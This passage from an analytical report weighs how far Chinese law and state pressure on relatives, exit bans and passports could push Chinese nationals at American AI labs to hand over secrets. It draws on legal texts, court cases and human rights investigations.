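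American officials have begun to apply the argument to individuals too. On 5 December 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe commented on Alice Huang, the Chinese businesswoman suspected of stealing secrets from Nvidia. Political Wire's *CIA Director Confirms Alice Huang's Chinese Spy Ties* (2026) cites a New York Times report that he had "broadly confirmed" ties between Huang and Chinese intelligence. The next day, Geraghty's *Enough With the Implausible 'Alice Huang Might Not Be a Spy' Spin* (2026), a post for the conservative magazine National Review, highlighted Ratcliffe's statement that the law requires all Chinese nationals to share information with the intelligence services.

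Clarke quotes Ratcliffe as saying that "any Chinese national" comes under Chinese law, "like the military civilian fusion law", and has to share information with the intelligence services and the government. Clarke thinks Ratcliffe meant the National Intelligence Law. If so, "share information" goes further than the wording of Article 7, and it is the point Daum disputes.

But Clarke's main objection would hold even if Ratcliffe had described the law accurately. A duty that applies to every Chinese citizen can't be evidence that one of them has ties to Chinese intelligence unless it is evidence that they all do. Clarke accepts that every Chinese citizen has a "theoretical obligation" to cooperate in intelligence work. He calls the idea that they are all actually doing so "preposterous", and doubts that Ratcliffe meant it.

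## Whether the law has been used, and whether the state needs it

Two web searches in Chinese and two in English found no case in which China punished a person or company, in China or abroad, under the National Intelligence Law for refusing to help its intelligence services. The searches did not cover Chinese court databases, American indictments or the testimony of defectors and emigrants, so there may be a case in those sources.

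Writers with good reason to cite a case don't cite one either. The columnist in The Cipher Brief, who thinks the law compels every Chinese citizen to collect intelligence, lists only foreign reactions to it, such as Sweden's 2020 ban on Huawei and ZTE equipment and Switzerland's 2023 closure of a Chinese-owned hotel next to an airbase. The columnist doesn't identify a demand from Chinese intelligence in any of these examples. He or she acknowledges that Huawei and TikTok deny having received one, but replies that Western governments have no way of knowing. Clarke and Carlsson both think the state can make people cooperate, but neither mentions anyone punished under this law for refusing.

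### What the silence shows

A refusal could easily stay secret. Article 7 forbids citizens to reveal what they know about intelligence work, so someone who complained publicly about a demand might commit a second offence. The penalties in Article 28 also leave few public records. An employer's reprimand goes into a personnel file, and the police can detain someone for 15 days without a trial. Only a criminal prosecution would produce a court judgment, and Chinese courts hear state secrets cases in private. Even a thorough search of court records would probably miss most cases.

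Records would also show no cases under the law if everyone who received a demand agreed to it, or if the state used other means to punish those who refused. For example, an official who wanted to hurt a reluctant businessman could send tax inspectors, and the records would show a tax case.

Still, the law has been in force for more than nine years, and many Chinese people have emigrated since it took effect. Chinese police normally give people they detain a written decision that names the legal basis. Someone who had been detained for two weeks for refusing to spy, and had since left China for good, could show that document to a journalist or an asylum officer. One such document citing Article 28 would be much better evidence than anything now available.

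The absence of cases is therefore some evidence that the services don't routinely use the law's penalties against people who live abroad. It is much weaker evidence about people in China, who have more reason to keep quiet, and almost no evidence about informal pressure, because an official can threaten someone's parents without citing a statute.

### What Beijing tells its citizens

The MSS does publicize other security cases. It releases "typical cases" as lessons for the public each year around China's National Security Education Day, 15 April, and local governments pass them on. For example, the town of Xinhang in Anhui province posted the 2023 cases on its website as legal education.

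One of the 2024 cases involved rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons. An executive surnamed Cheng, who worked at a Chinese rare earths company, got to know an employee at the Shanghai branch of a foreign metals company. On instructions from a foreign colleague, the employee offered Cheng money for details of China's purchases and stockpiles, according to a translation of the state television report by CISTEC, a Japanese organization that advises on export controls. The authorities took "compulsory measures", a term that covers detention and arrest, against the people involved. SCMP, the Hong Kong newspaper, reported another case in which security authorities in Guangdong punished a man surnamed Li, whose consulting firm had allegedly helped a foreign NGO investigate conditions in Xinjiang.

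Cheng and Li got into trouble for dealing with foreigners, and neither had refused a request from the MSS. The MSS chooses which cases to publish, so these two are better evidence of what it wants citizens to learn than of everything it does. If it wanted citizens to fear refusing, it could publish a case about refusal, though that would make it harder for the Foreign Ministry to reassure other governments.

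The lesson is mostly about watching for spies. Article 4 of the intelligence law, in the National People's Congress text, directs the services to combine specialist work with the "mass line" (群众路线), the Party's term for relying on and mobilizing ordinary people. The Counter-Espionage Law of 2014 had already directed the state security organs to "mobilize and organize" the public against espionage. In practice this often means asking for tips. The state security department in Liaoning province announced a number for text-message tips as early as 2011, according to the Government of Canada paper. Under rules the MSS issued in June 2022, informants can receive certificates or cash, with more than 100,000 yuan for the most valuable information.

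In August 2023 the Ministry of State Security complained that some Western media had maliciously misread the revised Counter-Espionage Law as "encouraging citizens to spy on each other", according to China Daily's *Espionage act is clear and transparent* (2023). The ministry could fairly say that reporting a suspected spy is different from spying on a neighbour, but people who hope for a reward may not be very careful about the difference.

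Chinese people who go abroad get a similar message. The translator David Cowhig has published MSS material from 2023 that warns of approaches by foreign intelligence agencies, and a 2024 warning about traps set for Chinese experts overseas. His *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026) links to both. In public, the MSS treats a Chinese scientist in California as someone the CIA might recruit, while American officials worry that China might recruit the same scientist.

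This publicity doesn't fit a columnist's claim in The Cipher Brief that the law's purpose was to tell Chinese people they had "no choice but to become intelligence collectors". If that were the purpose, the education campaigns would probably say something similar, but they seem to concentrate on keeping secrets and reporting foreigners. However, no intelligence service would publicly ask people to steal an American company's files, so the publicity is evidence only of what the state tells everyone. An officer may say something very different to an engineer in private.

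### What the denials cover

Chinese officials have repeatedly denied that the law forces anyone to spy abroad, but most of their denials are about companies. At a conference in Munich in February 2019, Mike Pence, then the US vice-president, called Huawei a security threat. Geng Shuang, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, replied that the American interpretation of the law was mistaken and one-sided, and that China would never force its companies to collect and hand over private data. CGTN, China's international state broadcaster, reported his remarks in *China denies forcing companies to collect intelligence*.

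Geng also defended citizens' duty to cooperate with their country's intelligence work as normal international practice, and denied only one use of it. He added that China opposes bypassing the usual channels of cooperation or applying domestic law unilaterally, presumably to suggest that Beijing wouldn't use its own law to obtain data in another country.

Zhang Yesui, who accepted in March 2019 that citizens have a duty to assist, also promised at the time that China would never ask companies to break the law, according to Philippine News Agency's *Chinese gov't says it won't use firms to gather intelligence*. Premier Li Keqiang went further on 15 March. Asked whether Beijing tells companies to spy on other countries, he answered "we will not do that", which Fox Business used as its headline. Inquirer's *China's premier denies Beijing tells companies to spy* (2019), an Associated Press story,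 described his denial as the government's highest-level attempt to calm Western fears.

In 2023 the MSS also said the Counter-Espionage Law was aimed at a "very small number" of criminal acts and denied that it would lead to the forced collection of data from foreign companies and individuals in China, Global Times reported. It was the fourth day in a row that the ministry had rebutted criticism of the law.

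An AI lab would learn little about its employees from any of these statements. Geng, Zhang and Li were defending companies such as Huawei, which would lose sales if foreign governments believed Pence. They did not promise that the intelligence services would leave alone individual Chinese citizens at foreign companies. Li's answer is also hard to reconcile with the American allegation that the MSS and the MPS paid private hackers for stolen data, unless he saw a difference between paying for data and telling someone to steal it.

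### A power older than the law

The Canadian paper, which the country's intelligence service published in 2018, describes the National Intelligence Law as a mixture of old practice and new organization. The old practice is what citizens would notice. According to the paper, the law gives official approval to things the services had long been seen to do:

- co-opting officials in other government agencies
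- "compelling cooperation from PRC citizens"
- taking over vehicles and lodging for operations
- asking for exemptions from customs inspections
- setting up temporary operational sites

The new part is mostly about who gives orders. The paper predicted a working group on intelligence under the Central State Security Commission, the Party body that oversees security policy, and similar groups in the provinces. These changes would matter a good deal to an MSS officer but would hardly affect a software engineer.

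The paper's list is plausible, but it gives no example of a citizen the services compelled to help before 2017. Other evidence supports its main point. Quartz's *What you need to know about China’s intelligence law* reported in 2017 that the state security organs and the police's domestic security units had until then mostly followed internal ministry documents. China already had public laws on state security and counter-espionage, but none on intelligence work. The services evidently gathered intelligence without one. For instance, the hacking campaign linked to the Hainan state security department began six years before the law.

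Some of the officials who deal most with Chinese people abroad aren't covered by the law. The Canadian paper points out that it leaves out the United Front Work Department, the Party body that cultivates people outside the Party, and a military office with a similar job. Both handle overseas Chinese "in ways that look like running a recruited agent". Article 14 covers requests from the intelligence services, so it is doubtful that it applies when an official from either body asks a researcher for a favour, though the researcher may not notice any difference.

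Carlsson similarly concludes that the law in itself makes no practical difference to Chinese citizens. In her view it confirms an existing practice, and people find it hard to resist the authorities because of basic power relations and custom, which don't depend on any statute. She also warns that not being a Chinese citizen doesn't protect people outside China from pressure, because they may have family or property there that the authorities can use against them.

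Carlsson isn't consistent about this. Elsewhere in the brief she suggests that a Chinese parent company could make it easier to comply with the law by replacing a foreign subsidiary's managers with Chinese citizens, because citizens have to cooperate. It isn't obvious why this would help if the law changes nothing in practice and citizenship matters less than family. The most likely reason is that Chinese citizens more often have parents, a flat or a future career in China. Citizenship would then be a rough sign of leverage, and an employer who could ask about those ties directly would learn more.

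The espionage researcher Matt Brazil (2021) argues in *China Espionage Research Update, Q2, 2021* that laws like this do more than record what the Party already did. He writes that China now has far more foreigners, large and powerful companies, and many citizens who know something about the rule of law elsewhere, so detailed laws make the country easier to govern and spies easier to catch. Brazil recalls that many commentators "reacted with a yawn" when the first of the recent espionage laws appeared, because they saw only practices from Mao's time.

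This is a fair objection, at least inside China. A state security officer who asks a bank in Shanghai for help can now cite an article that the bank's lawyers will recognize. That gives the bank's manager a reason to agree and an excuse if someone later complains. But Brazil's argument depends on Chinese institutions that take Chinese law seriously. An engineer's employer in California has no reason to, so the law can work there only through what the engineer believes or fears.

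### An engineer in San Francisco

Suppose a Chinese engineer works at an AI lab in San Francisco on a work visa. Her parents live in Hangzhou. A man messages her, says he is from the provincial state security department, and asks for an internal report comparing two methods of training a model. She refuses.

If the man is telling the truth, Article 14 lets his department ask citizens for "necessary" help, and Article 7 probably applies to her even though she lives abroad. She has no easy way to check who he is. Article 16 requires officers to show identification when they question people or take files, but Article 14 has no such requirement. The drafters clearly expected impostors, because Article 30 punishes people who pose as intelligence officers to commit fraud or extortion. She could cite Article 19, but it forbids officers to leak trade secrets, not to obtain them.

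The department would next have to decide that her refusal counts as obstruction. Daum thinks a simple refusal doesn't, and Clarke isn't sure. If the department took the harshest view, it could ask her lab to discipline her, but the lab would ignore the request. That would leave a warning or, once she is back in China, up to 15 days in detention.

China's general law on minor public-order offences adds little. The National People's Congress text of the 2025 revision says in Article 5 that the law applies to acts committed inside China unless another law provides otherwise, and she refused in San Francisco. A criminal charge would require her refusal to have had serious consequences, which would be difficult to show when all she did was withhold her employer's report.

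So if the engineer weighed only the two countries' laws, she would refuse to send the report. She would risk fairly little under the Chinese statute by refusing, but sending it could put her in an American prison for up to 15 years for economic espionage. The Chinese state promises to protect and even rescue people who help it. As of 2018, however, the Canadian paper found no public example of Chinese intelligence services helping an agent escape prosecution, and they usually left agents to manage on their own.

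Without the statute, the man could still ask how her father is. He could arrange for police in Hangzhou to visit her parents, hint that her passport may be difficult to renew, or suggest that she might not be able to leave China after her next visit. He wouldn't have to decide whether she had obstructed anything, and he may never have to carry out the threat, since she can't test whether he is bluffing without risking the consequences.

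This kind of pressure has limits too. The man needs to know who her relatives are, and he may need help from officials who are busy with other work. If she goes to the FBI, he could lose the operation, and it might be described in an indictment. She might also send him a useless or false report, and he would have trouble recognizing it. He might well decide to begin with money or flattery and leave her parents out of it.

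The statute still gives an intelligence officer one advantage, which is that he can tell a Chinese national abroad that Chinese law requires her to help, without threatening anyone. That claim is at least roughly true, and it might sway someone who is patriotic or wants to stay on good terms with the authorities. It would be less useful against a colleague who has become American, though the officer could still apply pressure by asking about that colleague's father.

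If China repealed Article 7 tomorrow, he would lose that argument and very little else.

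## Pressure through relatives in China

Chinese police and intelligence officers put pressure on people abroad through their families, and investigators have documented their methods. Most of their targets are fugitives accused of financial crimes or critics of the government. The officers want the fugitives to return to China and the critics to keep quiet, and they have made some emigrants inform on others. None of the cases that the main investigations describe in detail involved a demand for an employer's technology.

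### From a protest to a parent's phone

The authorities first have to connect someone abroad with a family in China, which they sometimes do quickly. Amnesty International's *On my campus, I am afraid* (2024) describes a student, "Rowan", who went to a commemoration of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown without giving her name or posting about it. Within hours, security officials had told her father to "educate" her to stay away from events that might harm China's reputation. Rowan concluded that someone had watched the event, which Amnesty finds reasonable. Police showed another student's parents transcripts of his chats with relatives on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app that many families depend on.

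Software may make this work easier. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the company banned a group of accounts whose users wrote like people in China's public security system, though it couldn't establish who employed them. The users had asked ChatGPT to design a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons". OpenAI added that Chinese government entities had earlier sought help drafting a proposal to track the travel of people they classed as high-risk and Uyghur-related. None of these requests involved relatives, but such monitoring would help officers decide whose relatives to visit.

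Police then find out what the family has to lose. When they visited the parents of "Jack", a recent graduate in Europe, they had already gathered the ages, workplaces and Party membership of about 20 of his relatives. The police said that if he carried on, his relatives' political background checks would be affected, which matter for government jobs and promotions. Jack worried most about a cousin who worked at a university.

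Officers, usually local police, then visit or telephone the parents and ask them to intervene. State security officers and Party officials sometimes take part. Some tell the parents to hide the visit, so the student hears only from an anxious parent. The parents of "Jordan", a student in the United States, asked him for a letter promising never to take part in American politics again. He suspected that the request came from the police, because his parents couldn't have seen his YouTube channel from inside China. His father later confirmed this on a video call by holding up a sign to tell him that someone was monitoring their conversation.

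Sometimes officers have a parent phone the activist while they wait. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) interviewed Jiang Shengda, a Beijing-born artist who leads a small group of Chinese activists in Paris. Plainclothes police had been visiting his parents for months before Xi Jinping's trip to France in May 2024. As Jiang prepared to speak at a protest during the trip, his mother called from Beijing, where it was late at night. He believed the police were making her call and didn't answer. After his speech, he learned that officers had also demanded to meet his father in the middle of the night. They had told his father that they could overlook some of what Jiang did abroad, but not if he embarrassed "the big leader".

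If talking fails, the officers can threaten the family's income and prospects. Students told Amnesty about threats to have relatives fired, block their promotions, pensions or education, and revoke their passports. In three cases, officials told or pressed parents to stop sending their child money. Amnesty could not confirm that the authorities had carried out the threats against relatives' jobs and schooling, but it cites press reports of similar punishments elsewhere. In one case, the authorities froze the bank account of a dissident's parents after he attended a Tiananmen memorial in Australia.

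Detention is the harshest step, and the clearest cases involve Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities from Xinjiang. Amnesty's earlier research found that Chinese police had sent relatives to "re-education" camps, or courts had given them long prison sentences, in connection with what family members did abroad. The authorities also detained relatives of US-based journalists at Radio Free Asia's Uyghur service because of the journalists' reporting. None of the students in the 2024 study, which included nobody from Xinjiang or Tibet, had a relative in detention, although police questioned the relatives of two students for several hours at a station. The Uyghur cases therefore may not show how the authorities would treat the family of a Han Chinese engineer from Hangzhou.

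ICIJ obtained an 84-slide police presentation from 2013, leaked from Tekes County, Xinjiang, that lists 18 ways to control people whom the state regards as threats. One is the "emotional influence of kinship", which means having a target's parents, children or wife talk them out of activism. Another is "cutting off oxygen", or reducing the target's income. The presentation was for domestic security officers, but ICIJ found that people abroad had experienced much the same treatment.

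These steps look much like the escalation that the Harris brothers' anonymous sources described, from a lost job to a jailed relative, which makes the brothers' account of the methods more believable. But their sources said the aim was to make people collect information, which is usually not the aim in the documented cases.

### Demands to return

The Ministry of Public Security launched Operation Fox Hunt in 2014 to bring back people accused of economic crimes. In 2015 it became part of Sky Net, a broader effort overseen by the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the Party's anti-corruption agency. According to Courthouse News, Beijing says Fox Hunt brings corrupt officials and other fugitives to justice, while Washington regards it as a way to threaten and harass dissidents abroad. Both descriptions fit some of the people involved, since China has serious corruption and the Party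 also uses corruption charges against political rivals.

The largest collection of cases comes from Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group. *Chasing Fox Hunt*, a 2024 report by Harth and Chen for the group, counts well over 12,000 returns from more than 120 countries between 2014 and 2023, based on official annual figures. It also examines the anti-corruption agency's own written explanation of its methods, which range from extradition to kidnapping. One method, "persuasion to return", involves putting pressure on relatives in China, stalking or threatening the person abroad, or both. Harth told the congressional commission on China that officials use this method more than any other.

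ICIJ's *China relied on extrajudicial means to force thousands of fugitives to repatriate* quotes an officer surnamed Li, who explained the reasoning by comparing a fugitive to a kite: "the body is overseas but the thread is inside China".

The total of 12,000 includes people who returned by other methods, so it is not a count of threatened families. Harth and Chen found individual accounts of only 283 returns in Chinese state and Party sources, covering at least 56 countries as well as Hong Kong and Macao. Their separate list, compiled from foreign media and campaign groups, has 49 people who were forced back and 38 who avoided returning. The share forced back, 56%, is not a reliable measure of how often the pressure works, because Chinese officials publicize their successes, while people who resist may go to a journalist or tell nobody.

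Police have also used persuasion on a much larger scale against people who are neither officials nor dissidents. In a separate campaign against telephone and online fraud, they reported persuading 230,000 people to return to China between April 2021 and July 2022. Harth and Chen treat that campaign as the same kind of operation. If the figure is roughly right, Chinese police can pressure a great many ordinary families when the leadership makes it a priority.

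Chinese police may pressure people even after they become foreign citizens. Harth and Chen retell a story from a book by a Chinese police officer who accompanied the Fox Hunt team. In Vancouver in 2014, a young officer met a man wanted for loan fraud, who said that he had become a Canadian citizen and would be hard to extradite. She warned him that the police might not be so gentle next time. The next day she named several of his associates and said they were under police control. He agreed to fly home. The book is propaganda, so its account of the conversation may not be accurate, but it shows what the police were happy to boast about.

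Chinese officials have also arrested relatives and pressed friends of people they were pursuing through Interpol, the international police organization, according to ICIJ's examination of about 50 cases. They pressed Jack Ma, the billionaire co-founder of Alibaba, to influence someone he knew. The targets included businesspeople and Uyghur activists.

### The father sent to New Jersey

The most detailed evidence comes from a trial in Brooklyn. China wanted a man and his wife, identified in court only as John Doe #1 and Jane Doe #1, on corruption charges. They lived in New Jersey and had kept their address out of public records. Zhu Yong, who lived in Queens, hired Michael McMahon, a retired New York police sergeant working as a private investigator, to find them. The officials who directed the operation included a police officer and a prosecutor from Wuhan, according to the US Department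 of Justice's announcement of the verdict, *Federal Jury Convicts Three Defendants of Interstate Stalking of Chinese Nationals*.

In April 2017 the officials brought the man's 82-year-old father from China to a relative's house in New Jersey to persuade his son to go back. The father had recently had a brain haemorrhage and was so frail that a doctor travelled with him. Officials also threatened to jail the man's sister in China. According to the US Department of Justice's 2023 account, they made the threat while the father was in the United States, but the department's later *Private Investigator Sentenced to 18 Months in Prison* says they made it to force him to travel there.

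The visit also allowed McMahon to find out where the son lived. He followed the family after the meeting and gave the address to the Chinese side. In September 2018 Congying Zheng and another man went there, pounded on the door and tried to get in. They left a note saying that if the son returned and spent ten years in prison, "your wife and children will be all right".

He didn't go back. In June 2023 a jury convicted McMahon, Zhu and Zheng, who later received sentences of 16 months to two years. McMahon insisted he had not known he was working for China, and President Trump pardoned him in November 2025 (*Trump pardons ex-NYPD officer who was convicted of helping China*, Macau Daily Times, 2025). His lawyer said the pardon corrected "a horrible injustice" (*Trump pardons ex-NYPD cop convicted of helping China stalk an expat*, The Independent). McMahon's defence was about what he knew, so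 it doesn't cast doubt on what the officials did to the father and sister.

In a second Fox Hunt case, Quanzhong An of Roslyn Heights, New York, repeatedly harassed a US resident and his family to pressure him to return to China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Leader of Multi-Year 'Operation Fox Hunt' Repatriation Campaign*. An pleaded guilty in May 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 20 months in prison in March 2025. The IRS (2025) put the total financial penalty at about $5 million, including about $1.3 million in restitution to the man and his family.

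Both operations took a lot of resources. In the New Jersey case, the Chinese side needed years, several officials and hired help in America to reach one man who had hidden his address. An AI researcher whose employer and city are on a public profile would be much easier to find.

### Demands for silence

Amnesty's study is the best evidence about ordinary students. Amnesty interviewed 32 people from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, with a median age of 24, who had studied in eight countries in Europe and North America. Ten said that officials in China had harassed their relatives to get the students to stop what they were doing abroad, which was mostly attending protests, putting up posters, posting online or speaking to the media.

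Amnesty had to rely largely on students' accounts, which often relayed what their parents had told them. It acknowledges that few students could prove the Chinese state was behind the surveillance or harassment they experienced abroad. The evidence for the family visits is stronger because the parents knew who had visited them. Students in six countries also gave strikingly similar accounts.

ICIJ's China Targets investigation, published in 2025, covered more people and drew on stronger documents. ICIJ and 42 media partners interviewed 105 people in 23 countries, including dissidents, Uyghurs, Tibetans, Hong Kongers and followers of the Falun Gong spiritual movement. Half of them said police or state security officials had intimidated and interrogated their relatives. Sixty believed Chinese officials or their helpers had followed or spied on them, and 22 reported physical threats or assaults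 by civilian supporters of the Party.

ICIJ journalists checked the accounts against secret recordings of police interrogations, screenshots and other material from the interviewees. They also had calls and messages between 11 security officers in China and nine people abroad. In one recording, an officer told a parent that their child in the United States must stop writing about politics or be banned from entering China, or from leaving it after a visit. Officers of both the MSS and the MPS took part in the intimidation.

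The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations of transnational repression "groundless" and said China doesn't reach across borders to target "so-called dissidents". The recordings and the Brooklyn trial make this denial very hard to believe.

The pressure silences some people. Jiang gave his speech in Paris anyway, but he said that police had used the same tactics on the families of other members of his group and that some of those members had left. Most of ICIJ's interviewees had not reported threats to the authorities where they lived, because they feared retaliation from China or doubted that anyone could help. Local police told some of those who did report threats that there was no evidence of a crime. An AI lab that wants its staff to report threats would face the same reluctance.

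Later findings suggest the campaign is continuing. ICIJ (2026) noted that Freedom House, an American group that studies democracy, found China to be the most prolific perpetrator of transnational repression in 2025. That finding ranks governments by their activity and doesn't measure how many families in China the police have visited.

### Demands for information

Some people have been pressured to spy on others as well as to keep quiet. ICIJ found court records of cases in which the Chinese authorities forced or lured dissidents and members of ethnic minorities into spying on their peers overseas. Swedish prosecutors have twice since 2009 accused Uyghur refugees of spying on other Uyghurs for China. The refugee accused in the second case, who had worked for the World Uyghur Congress, an exile organization, denied it. "Forced or lured" covers very different situations, from an informant who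 wanted money to one who wanted to get a brother out of a camp.

These cases come closest to what American officials fear at AI labs, because the state used emigrants to secretly collect information. But the information was about other emigrants, whom the security services already regarded as enemies. An informant in an exile group can report who came to a meeting without breaking into anything or understanding any technology.

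Amnesty found less of this among students. Nearly half feared that other students might report them, but none of the 32 described Chinese officials asking them for information during their studies. This is weak evidence against the claim that every Chinese student at Berkeley had to check in with a handler. An officer looking for informants might well avoid outspoken students, and an informant would be unlikely to volunteer for an Amnesty interview.

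In mid-2023, provincial security officers and officials from the United Front Work Department visited the parents of "James", who was about to graduate from a European university and had stopped his public activism two years earlier. They asked about his plans after his studies, his finances and where he was living. Nobody asked James for anything. The visit could have been the first step in an attempt to recruit him, but officers would ask the same questions if they wanted to know whether a former activist was coming home.

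American politicians sometimes claim, without citing a case, that China also uses this pressure to obtain technology. At the House Select Committee on the CCP's June 2026 hearing, *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States*, the chairman, John Moolenaar, said that the Party exploits family ties and other vulnerabilities to make people support its positions, silence criticism "or pass along information". The first two demands are well documented. For the third, his opening statement gave no example of officials threatening a person's relatives. The only offender he named was a former mayor of Arcadia, California, who pleaded guilty to acting as a Chinese agent, and he didn't suggest that anyone had coerced her.

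*Call for inputs on Enforced Disappearances in the context of transnational repression* (2026), a submission by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, includes "former insiders with access to sensitive business or political information" among the people whom states target abroad. The state is trying to stop these insiders from revealing its secrets, whereas it would be trying to get information from an engineer at an American lab.

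### From activists to engineers

All these researchers sought out people whom the Chinese state had reason to pursue. ICIJ interviewed people because the authorities had targeted them, and many of Amnesty's students had joined protests or criticized the government. The samples therefore can't be used to estimate a rate for Chinese people abroad in general. For example, Amnesty's study doesn't support applying its ten in 32 to all of the estimated 900,000 Chinese students overseas, which would mean officials had harassed the families of about 280,000 of them.

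Because of the same selection, these studies could easily miss engineers. An engineer who had given in to a threat and copied files would have committed a serious crime and would be unlikely to tell Amnesty. One who had refused might also stay silent to protect their parents. Prosecutions for technology theft are a better place to look, because a defendant would have a strong reason to tell the judge if Chinese police had threatened their parents.

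People who worry about the AI labs are right that the Chinese state is able and willing to put pressure on relatives. The studies show that it can find someone's relatives quickly and that its officers will threaten them over a poster or a speech. Officials sent a sick man of 82 across the Pacific in pursuit of a corruption suspect, and it is hard to see why they would have scruples about doing the same for a valuable AI secret.

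It is harder to force someone to steal by threats than to force them to stay silent. A student who is told to stop protesting can obey by staying at home, and the police can easily check whether she has. An intelligence officer can't so easily check whether an engineer has handed over a genuine training method. Publicity can also help the police silence activists, because those who hear that another activist's parents were visited may become more careful. But an intelligence officer who threatens an engineer's parents needs everyone in both countries to keep quiet for as long as the engineer is useful.

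For these reasons, officers may seldom threaten engineers, which would explain the lack of technology cases in these studies. Or they may threaten engineers fairly often, and almost nobody finds out.

An anonymous survey of Chinese engineers and scientists who have never been politically active could help to tell the two apart. It would need to ask whether any official had contacted the respondent's relatives, and whether the official had asked about the respondent's work. Even a few dozen detailed answers from AI researchers would be more informative on this question than another hundred interviews with dissidents.

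## Exit bans, passports, scholarships and property

Chinese officials can also put pressure on a researcher directly. They can stop her from leaving China after a visit, refuse her a new passport, demand that she repay a scholarship or block access to her savings. She has more control over these risks than over what happens to her parents, since she can stay out of China, repay the scholarship or sell her flat. But staying out of China may mean not seeing her family for years.

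### Who can stop someone from leaving

After the revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect in July 2023, Safeguard Defenders counted at least 15 Chinese laws that allow exit bans. The revised law allows bans on anyone suspected of espionage, including foreigners, and on Chinese nationals who the authorities think may harm national security once abroad.

The main statute on exit bans is the Exit and Entry Administration Law of 2012. Article 12 bars criminal suspects from leaving China and lets courts stop people with unsettled civil cases. Central government departments can also stop a citizen whose departure they think may endanger national security or interests. Anti-corruption investigators have a separate power to stop people under investigation "and other relevant persons", who need not be suspects. The legal scholar Lili Song, whom the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada cites in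 a survey of these laws, found that some provisions don't make clear which agency may enforce them.

A new regulation, State Council Order No. 841, took effect on 15 September 2026. Two of its provisions matter for people who work abroad, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026):

- Citizens whose "unlawful or criminal activities abroad" endanger national security and interests can be kept in China for six months to three years after they return. A central government department can decide this, and so can the government of their home province once an embassy or another body has verified what they did.
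- Citizens who break export-control or technology-transfer rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security can be kept in China with no fixed time limit.

The authorities must normally explain an exit ban in writing and say how to challenge it, but they need not if doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

The first provision might give Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law some of the force it lacks. If a citizen in California breaks Chinese law by refusing to help the MSS, a provincial government could decide that the refusal harmed China's interests and, if she returned, bar her from leaving China for up to three years. That is a much more serious threat than 15 days in detention. But this reading would stretch the provision considerably, and nobody seems to have tried it yet.

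At least 53,000 people, Chinese and foreign, were under exit bans in 2024, and the number has risen every year since 2018, according to CECC's *China Monitor #1*. The figure comes from China's Supreme People's Court, so it probably covers mostly bans over debts and lawsuits and misses many imposed by the police or the MSS. The Dui Hua Foundation, an American human rights group, estimated that over 30 Americans were under bans in September 2024. An expert quoted by ABC17 News thought that most bans have a legitimate legal basis but that the authorities misuse some, including for political reasons.

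### Americans who couldn't fly home

In the summer of 2025, China stopped Chenyue Mao, a Shanghai-born American who worked for Wells Fargo in Atlanta, from leaving after a visit. The bank suspended all employee travel to China (Bloomberg, *Wells Fargo Halts China Travel After Banker’s Exit Blocked*, 2025). China's foreign ministry said Mao was involved in a criminal case and had to cooperate with the investigation (Reuters, in The Sun Malaysia, *US government employee blocked from leaving China amid tensions*). The authorities lifted the ban that September, when a meeting between Trump and Xi seemed likely (Bloomberg, *China Lifts Wells Fargo Banker’s Exit Ban in US Trade Talks*, 2025).

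At about the same time, China barred an employee of the US Patent and Trademark Office from leaving. He was a Chinese American army veteran who had gone to see relatives, and he had allegedly left his government job off his visa application (Washington Free Beacon's *China Bars US Citizen, a Commerce Department Employee, From Leaving*). Newsday reported that the State Department had confirmed the ban. In October 2025, CECC (2025) told President Trump that a US government employee on a personal trip, apparently the same man, was still under an exit ban. The reported reason for his ban was the visa application, though the patent office also holds unpublished patent applications that a foreign government might well want to read.

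Youlin Chen's case is more serious because police arrested him. Chen is a Chinese-born American seismologist who studies how to detect North Korean nuclear tests. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and the State Department funded his research, and one of his reports used data from seismic stations in China, according to KRDO. The arrest took place at Beijing's main airport in November 2024, as he was about to board a flight to Boston (CBS News' *China rejects report that U.S. scientist Youlin Chen is being wrongfully detained*, 2026). He faces trial on spying charges, as Reuters journalist Jonathan Landay first reported in July 2026. China denies that the detention is wrongful. Chen's case should worry any Chinese-born scientist with government funding, though he is accused of spying on China, while American officials worry about people who spy for it.

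The State Department's *Travel advisory* (2026) lists four uses of exit bans: making people take part in official investigations, settling civil disputes in favour of Chinese citizens, getting a relative or associate to return from abroad, and gaining leverage over foreign governments. The list does not include obtaining technology, but the department also says that Chinese officials have told some Americans they could leave only if they gave certain testimony, even when the Americans said it would be false. An officer could likewise tell an engineer that they could leave only if they handed over a training method.

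### A visit home

A Chinese engineer at an American lab may not learn of an exit ban until she is at the airport trying to leave China. If she is on a work visa, she could easily lose her job after six months in China.

A long exit ban would be a poor way to steal model weights from a researcher's employer, since she can't copy them from China if the lab has cut off her access. An officer who wanted the weights would do better to let her fly back and threaten to stop her from leaving on her next visit. But if a researcher can explain an important method in ten minutes, as Harris and Harris were told, an officer who wanted ideas would need only an afternoon with her before her flight. Counts of exit bans wouldn't include a delay that short. No public case shows that this has happened to an employee of an American AI lab.

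A green card doesn't protect its holder from an exit ban, and American citizenship may not either. The State Department warns green card holders and US citizens of Chinese heritage that they may be targets. Chinese authorities are holding Gao Zhen, an artist with a green card, over his work and have barred his wife and their American son from leaving. The authorities may not recognize the American citizenship of people who enter China on Chinese documents. The department also knows of Americans of Chinese descent who entered on US passports and still got exit bans from officials who denied that they were American.

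A lab can forbid business trips to China, as Wells Fargo did, but it has much less control over personal trips, such as a visit to a sick parent. It can still keep work laptops out of China and suspend remote access during the trip, though these measures don't protect information the employee remembers.

### Passports

Article 13 of China's Passport Law requires the authorities to refuse a passport to anyone who a central government department believes will undermine national security or cause major losses to the state's interests. Article 15 lets the police and state security organs seize the passport of a party to a case. A human rights lawyer told the Canadian refugee board that most people whose passports are confiscated aren't parties to any pending case. One activist got around these controls after police refused to return his passport because he was on an exit ban list. He reported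 it lost, obtained a new one and left the country in 2021.

Chinese consulates handle passport renewals for citizens abroad, so they can refuse one even to someone who never returns to China. The clearest cases involve Uyghurs, whom consulates have told to go back to Xinjiang if they wanted a new passport.

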